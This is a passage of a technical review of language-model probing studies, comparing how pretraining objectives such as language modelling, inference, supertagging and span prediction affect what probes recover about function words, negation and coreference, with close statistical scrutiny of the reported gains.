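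These comparisons involve layers of one model and an untrained network. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, tested whether rankings of different encoders stay the same when the probe changes. Their seven encoders included averaged word vectors, an untrained LSTM, BERT, and networks trained on translation, natural language inference and a variant of skip-thought. They scored each on nine English tasks, using four types of classifier and six training-set sizes from 2,000 to 100,000 examples.

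Scores from logistic regression, a linear probe, mostly agreed with those from a hidden-layer probe. The correlation between their scores for the seven encoders averaged 0.79 but fell to 0.48 for the worst combination of training-set sizes. Scores from Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats every number in a vector as independent evidence, had average correlations of only about 0.2 with those from the other two. Naive Bayes is a poor choice for vectors whose numbers are closely related, so the 0.79 is more relevant to ordinary probing studies. Eger and colleagues counted any correlation with weak statistical support as zero, which lowers the averages. Logistic regression trained on 10,000 examples gave the ranking most typical of all the settings. The usual 100,000 examples gave less stable results. Eger and colleagues point out that agreement between settings doesn't make a ranking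 correct, since different probes may share the same bias.

Probes of the same type can differ in size from model to model. For 45 tags, a linear probe needs 45,000 weights if each vector has 1,000 numbers, but only 13,500 if it has 300. Zhang and Bowman removed this difference for most of their networks by matching the vector sizes, but a probe may still memorise words more easily from one model's vectors than from another's.

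Small gaps between objectives are therefore an unreliable basis for ranking them. The BiLM led translation on parts of speech by 0.4 points. Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised the scores of the untrained LSTM and ELMo's first layer by amounts that differed by 0.7 points, so another probe could plausibly reverse that lead. The eight-point gap on supertags between translation and the forward-only language model is much more reliable, since it is about twice the largest difference in gains in the table above. These are rough comparisons across different models and tasks, and the only direct check is to repeat a study with several probes and training-set sizes.

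In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual direction of probing with an "encoding probe", a linear regression that reconstructs a model's vectors from known features such as the word, its part of speech and its place in the parse tree. They then remove one group of features and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets. Because the other features stay in the regression, removing the grammatical ones measures only what they add beyond the word itself. In the text and speech models they tested, syntactic and lexical features each contributed independently.

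The method also puts different features on a common scale, which ordinary probes don't. An ordinary probe identified speakers from a speech model's vectors with 94.5 percent accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3 percent, but these accuracies don't show whether speaker identity or speech sounds shape the vectors more. When Shen and colleagues compared speech models with the same architecture but different training objectives, the contribution of speaker features varied widely. But their regression can separate only the features that researchers think to include, and it can't show whether the model uses any of them.

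## Do different objectives teach different things about meaning?

Function words such as "not", "but" and "below" have little content of their own, but they can reverse or otherwise change a sentence's meaning. *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension* (Kim, Patel et al., 2019) uses them to test whether different pretraining objectives teach different things about meaning. Its LSTM networks are now obsolete, but few other studies have used tests of meaning to compare so many objectives on one architecture.

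### Nine tasks made from small changes

Kim and colleagues edited real sentences by changing a function word or a sentence boundary, or by adding a negation, and asked annotators to judge the results. This gave them 3,544 examples in nine tasks.

In four of the tasks, the probe decides whether a text is natural. The conjunction task includes "Rooms very clean but smelled very fresh", which has acceptable grammar for a hotel review but is odd because the two halves don't contrast. A similar task changes question words, and another changes articles. In the fourth, the researchers joined two Wikipedia sentences, removed the punctuation and capitals, and either split the text in the right place or moved the split by a few words.

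The other five tasks use pairs of sentences from MNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference. For example, "With a single jerk the man's head tore free" implies that his head tore free "from a single jerk" but not "without a single jerk". For negation, Kim and colleagues chose pairs containing antonyms and made 16 versions of each pair by applying every combination of swapping the antonym and adding "not" to either sentence. "This is a common problem" implies "This is not an uncommon issue we are facing", but "This is not a common problem" doesn't.

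Three annotators judged each example, and the researchers discarded examples without a majority judgment. For the naturalness tasks, they also discarded examples where the majority disagreed with the expected label. Some of the remaining labels are debatable. Individual annotators matched the final label 83 percent of the time overall and 77 percent on prepositions.

### Seven objectives on one network

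Every encoder was a two-layer bidirectional LSTM, except the language model, which was a BiLM. All received context-free word vectors from ELMo, so even the "untrained" encoder used word knowledge from language modelling. Kim and colleagues included objectives from earlier comparisons, along with predicting the connective between two clauses ("discourse" below) and matching captions to images. They then froze the encoders and trained the probes.

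The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Untrained | Language model | Inference | CCG | Translation | Discourse | Skip-thought | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question words | 51 | 67 | 55 | 63 | 55 | 53 | 54 | 52 |
| Articles | 59 | 72 | 61 | 66 | 61 | 60 | 59 | 62 |
| Conjunctions | 53 | 63 | 68 | 61 | 59 | 63 | 57 | 55 |
| Sentence boundaries | 51 | 71 | 62 | 82 | 68 | 59 | 61 | 70 |
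| Negation | 55 | 53 | 59 | 50 | 55 | 56 | 50 | 49 |
| Prepositions | 46 | 45 | 50 | 45 | 47 | 47 | 42 | 41 |
| Spatial words | 54 | 54 | 62 | 45 | 55 | 55 | 40 | 40 |
| Quantifiers | 62 | 60 | 65 | 58 | 61 | 61 | 54 | 60 |
| Comparatives | 48 | 55 | 53 | 48 | 56 | 55 | 45 | 54 |
| **All examples** | 54 | 62 | 60 | 60 | 58 | 57 | 54 | 55 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that language modelling is the most useful objective on average, but that no objective is best at everything. They also point out several intuitive patterns. Inference training helps with negation, supertagging helps with sentence boundaries, and caption matching seems to make prepositions harder.

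The average depends on the mix of tasks. Language modelling's advantage over the untrained encoder comes almost entirely from the four naturalness tasks, where it averages 68 percent and the untrained encoder averages 54. On the five inference tasks, both average 53. The average also gives more weight to tasks with more examples, so negation, with 591, counts for more than comparatives, with 89. If each task counts equally, language modelling scores 60.0, inference 59.4 and supertagging 57.6.

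BERT scored 69 percent overall, but this isn't comparable with the other scores because the researchers adjusted all of BERT's weights instead of freezing them. BERT scored 97 percent on conjunctions and 90 on sentence boundaries, but only 50 on question words and 52 on articles, where guessing would score 50. Kim and colleagues see these low scores as weaknesses in BERT. It seems at least as likely that adjusting such a large network on about 400 examples failed for those two tasks.

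### Which differences are larger than the noise?

A score based on a few hundred examples depends partly on which examples the researchers happened to collect. If the true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent examples, the standard error of the score is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The nine tasks average 394 examples. With $n=400$ and $p=0.5$, the standard error of a score is 2.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two scores is about 3.5 points if their errors are independent. The table shows this calculation for the best objective on each task.

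| Task | Examples | Best objective | Gain over untrained | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question words | 584 | Language model | 16 | 2.8 |
| Articles | 508 | Language model | 13 | 3.0 |
| Conjunctions | 456 | Inference | 15 | 3.2 |
| Sentence boundaries | 478 | CCG | 31 | 2.9 |
| Negation | 591 | Inference | 4 | 2.9 |
| Prepositions | 358 | Inference | 4 | 3.7 |
| Spatial words | 157 | Inference | 8 | 5.6 |
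| Quantifiers | 323 | Inference | 3 | 3.8 |
| Comparatives | 89 | Translation | 8 | 7.5 |

The gain is more than four times its standard error on all four naturalness tasks, but no gain on the inference tasks reaches twice its standard error. Two standard errors is a lenient threshold here, because testing seven objectives against the untrained encoder on nine tasks gives 63 comparisons, and about three would pass by chance.

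These standard errors are probably too large, because the encoders answered the same questions and some of the chance variation cancels out when their scores are compared. If exactly one encoder was right on 20 percent of the negation examples, for instance, the standard error would fall from 2.9 to 1.8 points, and the 4-point gain would just pass. Kim and colleagues' published scores aren't enough to tell whether it does.

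To measure noise, Kim and colleagues gave the untrained encoder five different sets of random weights. Its scores had a standard deviation of about 1 point. A gain of 4 points is large by comparison, but this estimate doesn't include variation from the choice of test examples, because all five versions were tested on the same ones. It also leaves out any variation that pretraining introduces.

The evidence for inference training is stronger when the five inference tasks are pooled. Over their 1,518 examples, the inference encoder scored 58.1 percent and the untrained one 53.9, a gain of 4.3 points with a standard error of 1.8. Kim and colleagues found that the gain on negation comes mostly from the word "not". On examples with an explicit "not", inference training raised accuracy from the untrained encoder's 43 percent to 53, and none of the other six objectives improved on 43. On antonyms,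 the inference and untrained encoders both scored 65. So the inference encoder probably learned something about "not", but not about negation in general.

The claim about captions and prepositions is weaker. Caption training lowered the score by 5 points, with a standard error of 3.7, and skip-thought training lowered it by almost as much. Kim and colleagues suggest that training on images helps an encoder learn the spatial senses of prepositions at the expense of abstract ones. Their example is "below", which can describe a position or a number, as in "below 125 percent". The caption and inference encoders each got seven of the 11 spatial uses right. On the six abstract uses, the inference encoder got three right and the caption encoder got none. If the two encoders were equally good, three such disagreements would still all favour the same one a quarter of the time. The explanation is plausible,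 but these results provide very little evidence for it.

### Other explanations for the pattern

The inference objective has an unfair advantage on the five inference tasks, because Kim and colleagues trained the probe for them on MNLI, the same dataset they used to train the inference encoder. The encoder had therefore already been trained to represent sentences for almost exactly the same task as the probe. Liu and colleagues had found this problem of related tasks with grammatical labels. The conjunction task is a fairer test, since its probe was trained on naturalness judgments of news sentences. Inference training still raised the conjunction score by 15 points, but its 5-point lead over language modelling is within twice the standard error.

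The inference probe is also powerful enough to work out much of the context itself, because it compares every word in one sentence with every word in the other and then runs another bidirectional LSTM over the result. On ordinary MNLI examples, it reached 73.8 percent with the untrained encoder, more than with any pretrained encoder except the one pretrained on inference (75.6). The differences between encoders on the inference tasks may be small partly because the probe depends little on the encoder.

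Those ordinary MNLI scores also help explain the losses. The supertagging (69.6), skip-thought (67.4) and caption (62.6) encoders had the three lowest MNLI scores and the three lowest averages on the function-word inference tasks. The caption encoder lost 11 points on MNLI but only 5 on prepositions, so its loss on prepositions doesn't need a separate explanation. Caption training may have discarded information that any inference probe needs.

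Language modelling has its own advantages on the tasks where it does best. Kim and colleagues took the examples for question words, articles and conjunctions from the same news corpus that trained the language model, though from a part reserved for testing. The tasks also resemble its training objective. A network trained to predict each word from its neighbours learns directly that "who" is unlikely in "I talked about who I live". This is a different skill from working out what a sentence implies, and whether it counts as understanding "who" is debatable.

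The amount of pretraining data ranged from 38,000 examples for supertagging to 30.3 million for language modelling. Kim and colleagues note that more data didn't reliably bring better scores, and that supertagging scored close to language modelling despite having the smallest dataset. Data size therefore can't be the whole explanation, but its effect can't be separated from the objective's because each objective was tested at only one size. They also found that the share of test words present in an encoder's pretraining data didn't significantly predict its score. That doesn't rule out an effect of the corpus, since "but" can be used quite differently in two corpora that share most of their words. Even with a fixed objective, *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) found that how much models relied on function words depended on how those words were used in the training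 text.

Most of these objections do not undermine the result for sentence boundaries. Supertagging beat language modelling by 11 points, with a standard error of 2.7, even though it was trained on a small amount of text from the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Wikipedia. Skip-thought and discourse training used Wikipedia text and did much worse. But recognising an incomplete sentence depends largely on grammar, as Kim and colleagues accept when they credit supertagging's emphasis on structure. This result is the largest effect in their suite, but it is therefore weak evidence that objectives teach different things about *meaning*.

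### A wider comparison

In *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?*, Wang, Hula and colleagues (2018) compared 19 pretraining tasks and combinations of tasks, using much the same network. They tested each encoder on GLUE, a benchmark of nine language tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase, inference and judging whether sentences are acceptable. GLUE measures how useful an encoder is and doesn't isolate particular aspects of meaning, but it shows whether Kim and colleagues' pattern holds elsewhere.

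Language modelling again came first among the single objectives. The table separates the acceptability task from the rest, and its last column averages the published scores.

| Objective | All nine tasks | Acceptability | Other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.2 | 16.9 | 74.6 |
| Language model (news) | 70.4 | 30.7 | 75.3 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 69.1 | 16.7 | 75.6 |
| Skip-thought | 68.7 | 16.0 | 75.3 |
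| Translation into German | 68.1 | 16.7 | 74.6 |

Here too, most of language modelling's advantage comes from spotting bad sentences. On the other eight tasks, it ties with skip-thought and is slightly behind inference training, which benefits from MNLI being one of the eight. When Wang and colleagues repeated the untrained baseline five times, the overall average had a standard deviation of 0.4, so differences of 0.3 points in the last column mean very little.

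Doing well on one task often didn't mean an encoder would do well on another. Across the pretrained encoders, scores for judging acceptability and scores for judging sentence similarity had a correlation of −0.60. In Wang and colleagues' trial runs, encoders pretrained on supertagging or caption matching didn't beat the untrained encoder, though supertagging tied for second place in Kim and colleagues' study.

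Wang and colleagues also tested the encoders on about 1,000 expert-written inference examples, sorted into four categories by the knowledge they require. On the examples involving logic, such as negation and quantifiers, the encoder trained on inference scored 17.7, the untrained encoder 12.5 and the encoder trained on news language modelling 9.1, where guessing scores about 0. Humans score roughly 80 on the full set, so all of these encoders did badly. They again trained the probe on MNLI, which favours the inference encoder, but that doesn't explain why the language-modelling encoder did worse than the untrained one in all four categories.

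*Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that a probe on an untrained transformer with 6.9 billion parameters scored 92.8 percent at identifying which of two people receives something. A high score on this task after pretraining would therefore provide little evidence of what the objective had taught the model.

### Would a second training run give the same answer?

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues trained several encoders for each objective. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters by training BERT 25 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the training text.

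The answer depends on the measure. Across the 25 frozen models, a probe that linked pronouns to people was right on 62.6 percent of test sentences, plus or minus 1.2 points. But the correlation between the probe's choices and the real share of women and men in each occupation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher who tested only one model could have found almost no gender bias or a great deal.

Sellam and colleagues therefore propose a test that accounts for both sources of luck. They call it the Multi-Bootstrap, and for two separately trained groups of models it works as follows:

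1. Draw a new set of training runs at random for each group, allowing repeats.
2. Draw a new set of test examples in the same way, and use it for both groups.
3. Calculate the difference between the groups' average scores.
4. Repeat many times and count how often the difference has the wrong sign. This share is the p-value.

The MultiBERTs paper uses a method called the Multi-Bootstrap to compare two ways of training on text with swapped gendered pronouns. Using such text from the start gave a bias correlation of 0.192, and adding it at the end gave 0.256. The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when only the training runs were resampled and 0.053 when only the test examples were. Resampling both raised it to 0.132, so the apparently strong result was no longer significant.

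For the comparison of two objectives $A$ and $B$, the idea can be written roughly as

$$\mathrm{SE}^2\approx\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{m}+\frac{v}{n},$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations between training runs, $m$ is the number of runs per objective, and $v/n$ is the error from having only $n$ test examples. With $m=1$, a study can't estimate the first term at all. If Kim and colleagues' encoders varied by 1.2 points, as the accuracies of the 25 BERT models did, the standard error for negation would rise only from 2.9 to about 3.3 points. More training runs would therefore have helped them less than more examples. For a 4-point gain to equal two standard errors, even without any variation between runs, they would have needed about 1,200 negation examples, twice as many as they had.

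Next-word models also give stable results on some tests and variable results on others. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Probes for seven properties, including sentiment, topic and word meaning, gave largely consistent results across runs. But on multiple-choice questions, two runs of the same size agreed only moderately (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and two of the ten runs at the largest size were clear outliers. Models above 100 million parameters represented semantic labels more efficiently than smaller ones, but the two groups had similar syntactic results. Comparing objectives using models of different sizes could therefore be especially misleading about meaning.

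Minimal-pair scores are noisy too. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) measured how an extra stage of training on artificial data changed BLiMP scores. In models trained on one web corpus, the reported spread of the changes reached 9.3 points for words that need a negative context and 5.9 for quantifiers, but was at most 1.5 for the overall score.

### Negation in newer models

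Recent work on negation leaves the role of training on natural language inference uncertain. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 systems on pairs of search queries that differ only in negation. A system had to rank the right document first for both queries, which random ranking would achieve 25 percent of the time. Scores differed significantly between models grouped by training objective ($p=0.00016$). Yet among models that read the query and document together, the only weak one had been trained on MNLI and a similar inference dataset.

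That doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' result, since ranking documents is a different task and the models differ in much besides their objective. For example, the five next-word models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, while most of the others had fewer than 400 million. Petcu and colleagues have shown that the groups differ, but we can't tell from their design whether the objective caused the difference.

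Starting from the same trained model gives a cleaner comparison. BERT often predicts "dog" for the hidden word in both "A beagle is a type of ___" and "A beagle is not a type of ___". In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) therefore further trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two objectives. One was to predict from a sentence whether the next one contains a negation. The other was to distinguish the real next sentence from a copy with its negation added or removed. Accuracy on questions about passages containing negation rose by 1.8 to 9.1 points.

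However, a model's accuracy can rise without the model handling negation consistently. Rezaei and Blanco also measured how often a model answered a question correctly for the original passage and all three edited versions. The second objective raised this rate from 3.6 to 11.1 percent in the larger BERT, but only from 3.4 to 3.6 percent in the smaller one.

*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) improved models' scores by training them further to predict negation in the next sentence. To test whether extra training alone could explain the gains, the researchers also continued training models on text containing negation with BERT's ordinary next-sentence objective. With that objective, scores fell substantially, often below those of the original models. This is good evidence that an objective can change how a model handles one aspect of meaning, although the researchers had designed the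 negation objective for that purpose.

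## Which objectives teach coreference?

A coreference probe receives the vectors for two marked phrases, called mentions, and predicts whether they corefer (refer to the same person or thing). In "Soon Mary was running the Paris office, and she loved it", the answer is yes for "Mary" and "she" and no for "Mary" and "it". Researchers have compared existing objectives on this task and designed new ones to teach it.

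### Where do the wrong pairs come from?

A coreference probe's score depends heavily on the pairs of mentions that do not corefer. Researchers have to create these pairs themselves, because OntoNotes, the usual corpus, marks only mentions that corefer.

For negative examples, Tenney and colleagues used every pair of mentions not marked as coreferent, which can make "no" by far the more common answer. If a sentence mentions Mary three times, the office twice and Paris once, only four of the 15 pairs corefer. They treat yes and no as two labels, so their F1 should be close to ordinary accuracy, and a probe that always answered "no" would score about 73 on this sentence.

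Liu and colleagues created one negative example for each coreferent pair. They kept the later word and replaced the earlier one with a random earlier word that belongs to a different entity. A probe that always answers no therefore gets 50% accuracy. No probe can distinguish the two pairs from the later word alone, because both contain it.

Both methods let a probe succeed through shortcuts. Two occurrences of "Mary" usually corefer, while a randomly chosen entity rarely has the same name. Even a linear probe can detect this match if it receives the element-by-element product of the two vectors, as Liu and colleagues' probe does. When two context-free vectors are identical, every element of the product is a square, so none is negative. The probe can also use gender and number to reject "Mary" and "he" without using context. Distance may also help if true antecedents tend to be closer than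 randomly chosen words and the vectors contain some information about position.

These shortcuts can interact with a model's biases. *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models* (2020) supports an earlier finding that LSTM language models strongly favour male referents. This bias could raise or lower a score, depending on how many of the test pronouns refer to men.

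Context-free vectors show how well a probe can score using shortcuts. They scored between 71.8 and 75.7 in Tenney and colleagues' study, and GloVe scored 73.0 in Liu and colleagues' study. The GloVe result is better evidence that words help even without context, because it is 23 points above guessing.

Tenney and colleagues' second dataset removes most of the shortcuts. It contains pronoun puzzles in the style of the Winograd schema, such as "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy". "They" agrees in number with both "characters" and "audiences", so the reader has to work out who would want people to be happy. Half of the pairs corefer, and context-free vectors scored only 52 to 54.

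### Five models on the same probe

These are the edge-probing results for both datasets. They are no guide to how well current models handle coreference.

| Model | OntoNotes, context-free | OntoNotes, full | Gain from context | Pronoun puzzles, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe | 72.9 | 79.2 | 6.3 | 54.3 |
| ELMo | 75.3 | 84.0 | 8.7 | 53.5 |
| GPT | 71.8 | 86.3 | 14.5 | 53.8 |
| BERT-base | 74.9 | 90.2 | 15.3 | 54.9 |
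| BERT-large | 75.7 | 91.4 | 15.7 | 61.4 |

On OntoNotes the differences are much larger than the confidence intervals, which are ±0.5 points or less. But the gains from context divide more clearly by architecture than by objective. The two LSTMs gain 6 to 9 points and the three transformers gain 14 to 16. GPT and BERT-base, both 12-layer transformers, differ by 3.9 points in their full scores but only 0.8 points in their gains. The results therefore don't establish that masked-word prediction teaches coreference best, next-word prediction second best and translation worst.

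Even that small difference could come from BERT's two-sided context, its extra text from Wikipedia or its additional training on sentence pairs. The sentence pairs might teach BERT to connect mentions in different sentences, whereas ELMo was trained on shuffled sentences and so could not follow a person from one sentence to the next.

On the pronoun puzzles, only BERT-large did noticeably better than its context-free vectors. This is weak evidence that it had an ability the other models lacked. The dataset has 379 test items, and the 95 percent interval for BERT-large is about ±6 points. Some of its training runs scored in the mid-50s and others in the high 60s. Its lead over BERT-base is just under two standard errors, if the errors are independent. Even if the lead is real, it would reflect size, since BERT-base has the same objective.

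### Does the ranking survive a simpler probe?

Liu and colleagues' linear probe put the models in the same order, although it used different negatives. With a learned mixture of layers, it gave these scores:

| Representation | Coreference |
|---|---|
| GloVe | 73.0 |
| ELMo, LSTM | 73.2 |
| ELMo, transformer | 75.5 |
| GPT | 76.5 |
| BERT-base | 77.9 |
| BERT-large | 81.2 |

The two versions of ELMo were trained with the same objective on the same newswire text, so the 2.3-point difference between them comes from their different networks. That is most of the 3.2-point difference between the original ELMo and GPT, which leaves only 0.9 points for the combined effect of GPT's size, training text and one-directional objective.

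In Liu and colleagues' study, the original ELMo barely beats GloVe on coreference, while in Tenney and colleagues' study, context raised ELMo's score by 8.7 points. Tenney and colleagues' probe has a hidden layer, so it may have extracted information that a linear probe can't. The studies also used different negative examples, which may have contributed to the difference. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models of the time captured little transferable information about coreference, which seems too strong given Tenney and colleagues' result.

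Coreference scores also depend on which layer is probed. In BERT-large, no layer from 0 to 17 scored above 76.2 on coreference, but layers 19 to 21 scored between 80.5 and 81.1. Layer 17 was the model's best layer for finding grammatical links, so a study that probed only the best layer for syntax would have missed most of BERT-large's advantage on coreference.

### Twelve objectives and almost no difference

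Liu and colleagues also tested coreference in their controlled comparison of twelve objectives, which used one architecture and one small corpus. The table gives five of the most relevant rows. GloVe scored 73.0 on the same task.

| Pretraining | Word vectors | First LSTM layer | Mixture of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLM | 71.8 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Conjuncts | 68.5 | 58.5 | 72.0 |
| Supertags | 67.8 | 62.1 | 70.1 |
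| None (untrained) | 66.3 | 62.8 | 69.7 |
| BiLM, 800 million words | 72.9 | 71.3 | 73.2 |

With the mixture of layers, all twelve objectives scored between 68.9 and 72.0, and the untrained network fell within that range. The highest score came from identifying conjuncts, which had the worst average over all nine target tasks. There is no sign that any objective taught this network much about coreference. GloVe's slightly higher score isn't surprising, since its vectors come from 840 billion words of web text.

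In the first LSTM layer, however, the BiLM scored about eight points above the supertagger. That layer still scored lower than the BiLM's own word vectors, so the gap probably doesn't reflect knowledge of coreference. As with named entities, word prediction probably preserves more of each word's identity than supertagging does, which would help a probe that relies on matching words.

The small corpus and the simple probe limit what this test can show. Still, ELMo, which was trained on 800 million words, did almost no better than its own word vectors with the same probe.

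### One objective on two networks

In *Probing for Referential Information in Language Models*, Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda (2020) compared an LSTM and a transformer trained on the same text with the same objective, next-word prediction. For each pronoun, the probe had to pick any token of a correct antecedent from the previous 60 tokens. They trained the probe on fewer than 5,000 pronouns, which left it little opportunity to learn the task on its own, and tested it on 45,665.

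| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Closest earlier mention | 56.1% |
| Closest earlier token with the same form as the pronoun | 61.3% |
| Probe on the LSTM | 64.8% |
| Probe on the transformer | 75.9% |

The second baseline links "she" to the previous "she". The LSTM's representations improve on that by 3.5 points, and the transformer's by 14.6. The transformer is also somewhat larger and better at predicting words, so architecture may not explain the whole difference, but the objective and the text can't explain any of it. The 11-point difference between the two models is nearly as large as the 12-point difference between CoVe and BERT-large on OntoNotes, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

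Sorodoc and colleagues then examined which antecedents the probe chose. Much of its success came from grammar. When the transformer's probe linked a singular pronoun to a noun phrase, the noun phrase was singular 98.7 percent of the time. It was also right more often when it chose another pronoun (82.6 percent) than when it chose a noun phrase (62.3 percent).

Accuracy fell as the share of mentions that were correct antecedents went down. Sorodoc and colleagues infer that the models do not fully track separate people and things. They may be right, but more wrong candidates would make the task harder for almost any method, including guessing. They conclude overall that both models represent grammar much better than reference, but do represent reference to some extent. *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity, Transformer-based models still sometimes refer to it* (2022) similarly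 summarizes earlier work as finding some coreference information in every representation tested, but not consistently for all entities.

Bridging is a related task in which matching words and agreement help much less. After "We looked at a house", "the door" means the door of that house, although the two phrases don't corefer. According to *Probing for Bridging Inference in Transformer Language Models* (2021), pretrained models capture some of the common-sense knowledge that such links require.

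### Predicting a hidden phrase from its edges

The evidence for the objectives designed to help with coreference comes from their creators' fine-tuning experiments, which adjust all of the network's weights on labelled examples. A fine-tuned score therefore measures how good a starting point the objective provides, not what a probe can recover from the frozen network.

Probing scores and fine-tuned scores can differ widely. The pronoun puzzles in Tenney and colleagues' suite come from a dataset called DPR. Frozen BERT-large scored 61.4 on the suite's puzzles, while fine-tuned BERT-large scored 80.1 on DPR. The fine-tuned model replaced the pronoun with a mask and compared the probabilities of the candidate names, a format closer to BERT's pretraining. A low probing score on these puzzles is therefore poor evidence that pretraining taught nothing useful for them.

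*SpanBERT* (Joshi, Chen and colleagues, 2019) changed BERT's objective in two ways. It hid runs of one to ten neighbouring words, averaging 3.8, instead of scattered pieces of words. It also added a boundary objective, in which the model predicts each hidden word from the vectors of the two tokens just outside the gap. If "the Paris office" is missing from "Mary was running the Paris office, and she loved it", the model has to predict "Paris" from the vectors for "running" and the comma, given that it is the second word in the gap.

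Let $h_j$ be the network's vector at position $j$. For a token $w$ hidden at position $i$, in a gap that runs from $s$ to $e$, the penalty is

$$\log\frac{1}{P(w\mid h_i)}+\log\frac{1}{P\big(w\mid g(h_{s-1},\,h_{e+1},\,q)\big)}.$$

The first term is ordinary masked-word prediction from the vector at the hidden position. In the second, a small network $g$ predicts the hidden token from only the two vectors just outside the gap and $q$, which encodes the token's position in the gap. Joshi and colleagues added this term because coreference systems usually represent a phrase largely by the vectors at its two ends.

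The SpanBERT paper also makes an unusually careful comparison by retraining BERT with the same text and network size as SpanBERT. On the OntoNotes test set, the released BERT scored 77.1 and the retrained version 78.3. Training on single long passages, without the task of judging whether two passages belong together, raised this to 78.8. SpanBERT scored 79.6, so the new objectives account for 0.8 of its 2.5-point lead over the released model. These scores aren't comparable with edge-probing scores, because this system also has to find the mentions and group them across a whole document.

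The development-set results separate the changes further:

| What the model learns to predict | Coreference |
|---|---|
| Random pieces of words | 77.7 |
| Whole words | 76.6 |
| Named entities, half of the time | 75.6 |
| Noun phrases, half of the time | 76.7 |
| Random runs of words | 76.4 |
| Random runs, single passages | 76.3 |
| Random runs, single passages, boundary objective | 79.0 |

Every way of hiding larger units led to lower coreference scores than hiding random pieces of words, and hiding names led to the lowest. Adding the boundary objective raised the score by 2.7 points, about half of which made up for the loss from hiding larger units.

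The boundary objective's success may come partly from its resemblance to the coreference system. Both rely on vectors at the edges of phrases, though the objective trains the vectors outside the phrase and the system uses those at its first and last words. Supertagging had a similar advantage on related tasks in Liu and colleagues' study. Question answering also depends on finding the edges of a phrase, but the boundary objective added at most 0.7 points on the three question-answering datasets in the same ablation.

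### Copying a repeated name

Ye, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Coreferential Reasoning Learning for Language Representation*, targeted coreference more directly. They assumed that when a noun occurs twice in a passage, both occurrences refer to the same thing. They trained their model, CorefBERT, to restore a hidden occurrence by pointing to another one in the passage. In "Mary runs the Paris office, and everyone there likes Mary", training might hide the second "Mary" and require the model to point to the first.

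If $h_i$ is the vector at the hidden position, the probability of copying from position $j$ is

$$P(j\mid i)=\frac{\exp\big((V\odot h_j)^{\top}h_i\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((V\odot h_k)^{\top}h_i\big)}.$$

The learned vector $V$ weights the dimensions by how useful they are for the comparison. For words split into several pieces, the model multiplies the probabilities for the first and last pieces. If the noun occurs more than twice, pointing to any of the other occurrences counts as correct. The model also keeps training on masked-word prediction, with four ordinary hidden words for every hidden repeat.

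Ye and colleagues started from the released BERT and trained it further on Wikipedia. They tested several versions on QUOREF, a set of questions about passages in which 78 percent of the answers require coreference:

| Model | F1 on QUOREF |
|---|---|
| Released BERT-base | 67.3 |
| Further training without sentence pairs | 70.6 |
| The same, hiding whole words | 70.1 |
| The same, hiding repeated nouns | 70.0 |
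| Repeated nouns with copying (CorefBERT) | 72.3 |

CorefBERT gained 5.0 points in total, but 3.3 of them came before any task involving repeated nouns was added. Ye and colleagues credit the removal of BERT's sentence-pair task. But their baseline score matches the released BERT's score in their main results, so the extra training may have helped too. Hiding repeated nouns brought no improvement until the model also had to copy them, which added 2.3 points.

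CorefBERT-base beat BERT-base by only 0.4 to 3.3 points on five pronoun tests. The largest of these gains, on PDP, is probably just two more correct answers, since all the published scores are consistent with a 60-question test. CorefBERT-large gained more on DPR, scoring 85.1 against BERT-large's 80.1.

The training signal is imperfect. Repeated nouns don't always corefer ("the office" can mean two different offices), and the task leaves out pronouns, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. It also directly rewards finding the same word elsewhere, one of the shortcuts a coreference probe can use. When Ye and colleagues applied the method to RoBERTa, a stronger model trained without sentence pairs, scores stayed the same on two of the five pronoun tests and rose by 0.8 to 1.7 points on the others.

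## Why do objectives that make no sense to humans score almost as well?

Researchers designed SpanBERT and CorefBERT to teach a particular skill. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), by contrast, in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, trained BERT to predict things with no obvious connection to language, such as the remainder when the sum of a hidden word's character codes is divided by a fixed number. They expected these models to learn much less than a model trained to predict the hidden words themselves, but the scores were close on most probes.

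### Five things to predict

The table shows the five objectives, using "running" in "Soon she was running the office" as the target.

| Objective | What the model must predict | Answer for "running" |
|---|---|---|
| Masked words | the hidden word | running |
| First character | the hidden word's first character, in 29 classes | r |
| Character codes | the sum of the hidden word's character codes, modulo 5 | 4 |
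| Random labels | a random number from 0 to 4 | 1, say |
| Shuffle detection | whether each visible token is original, moved or random | original |

Computers store each character as a number (114 for "r"). The numbers for "running" add up to 769, and the word's label is the remainder after division by 5, which is 4. Alajrami and Aletras call guessing such a label "an almost impossible task for a human".

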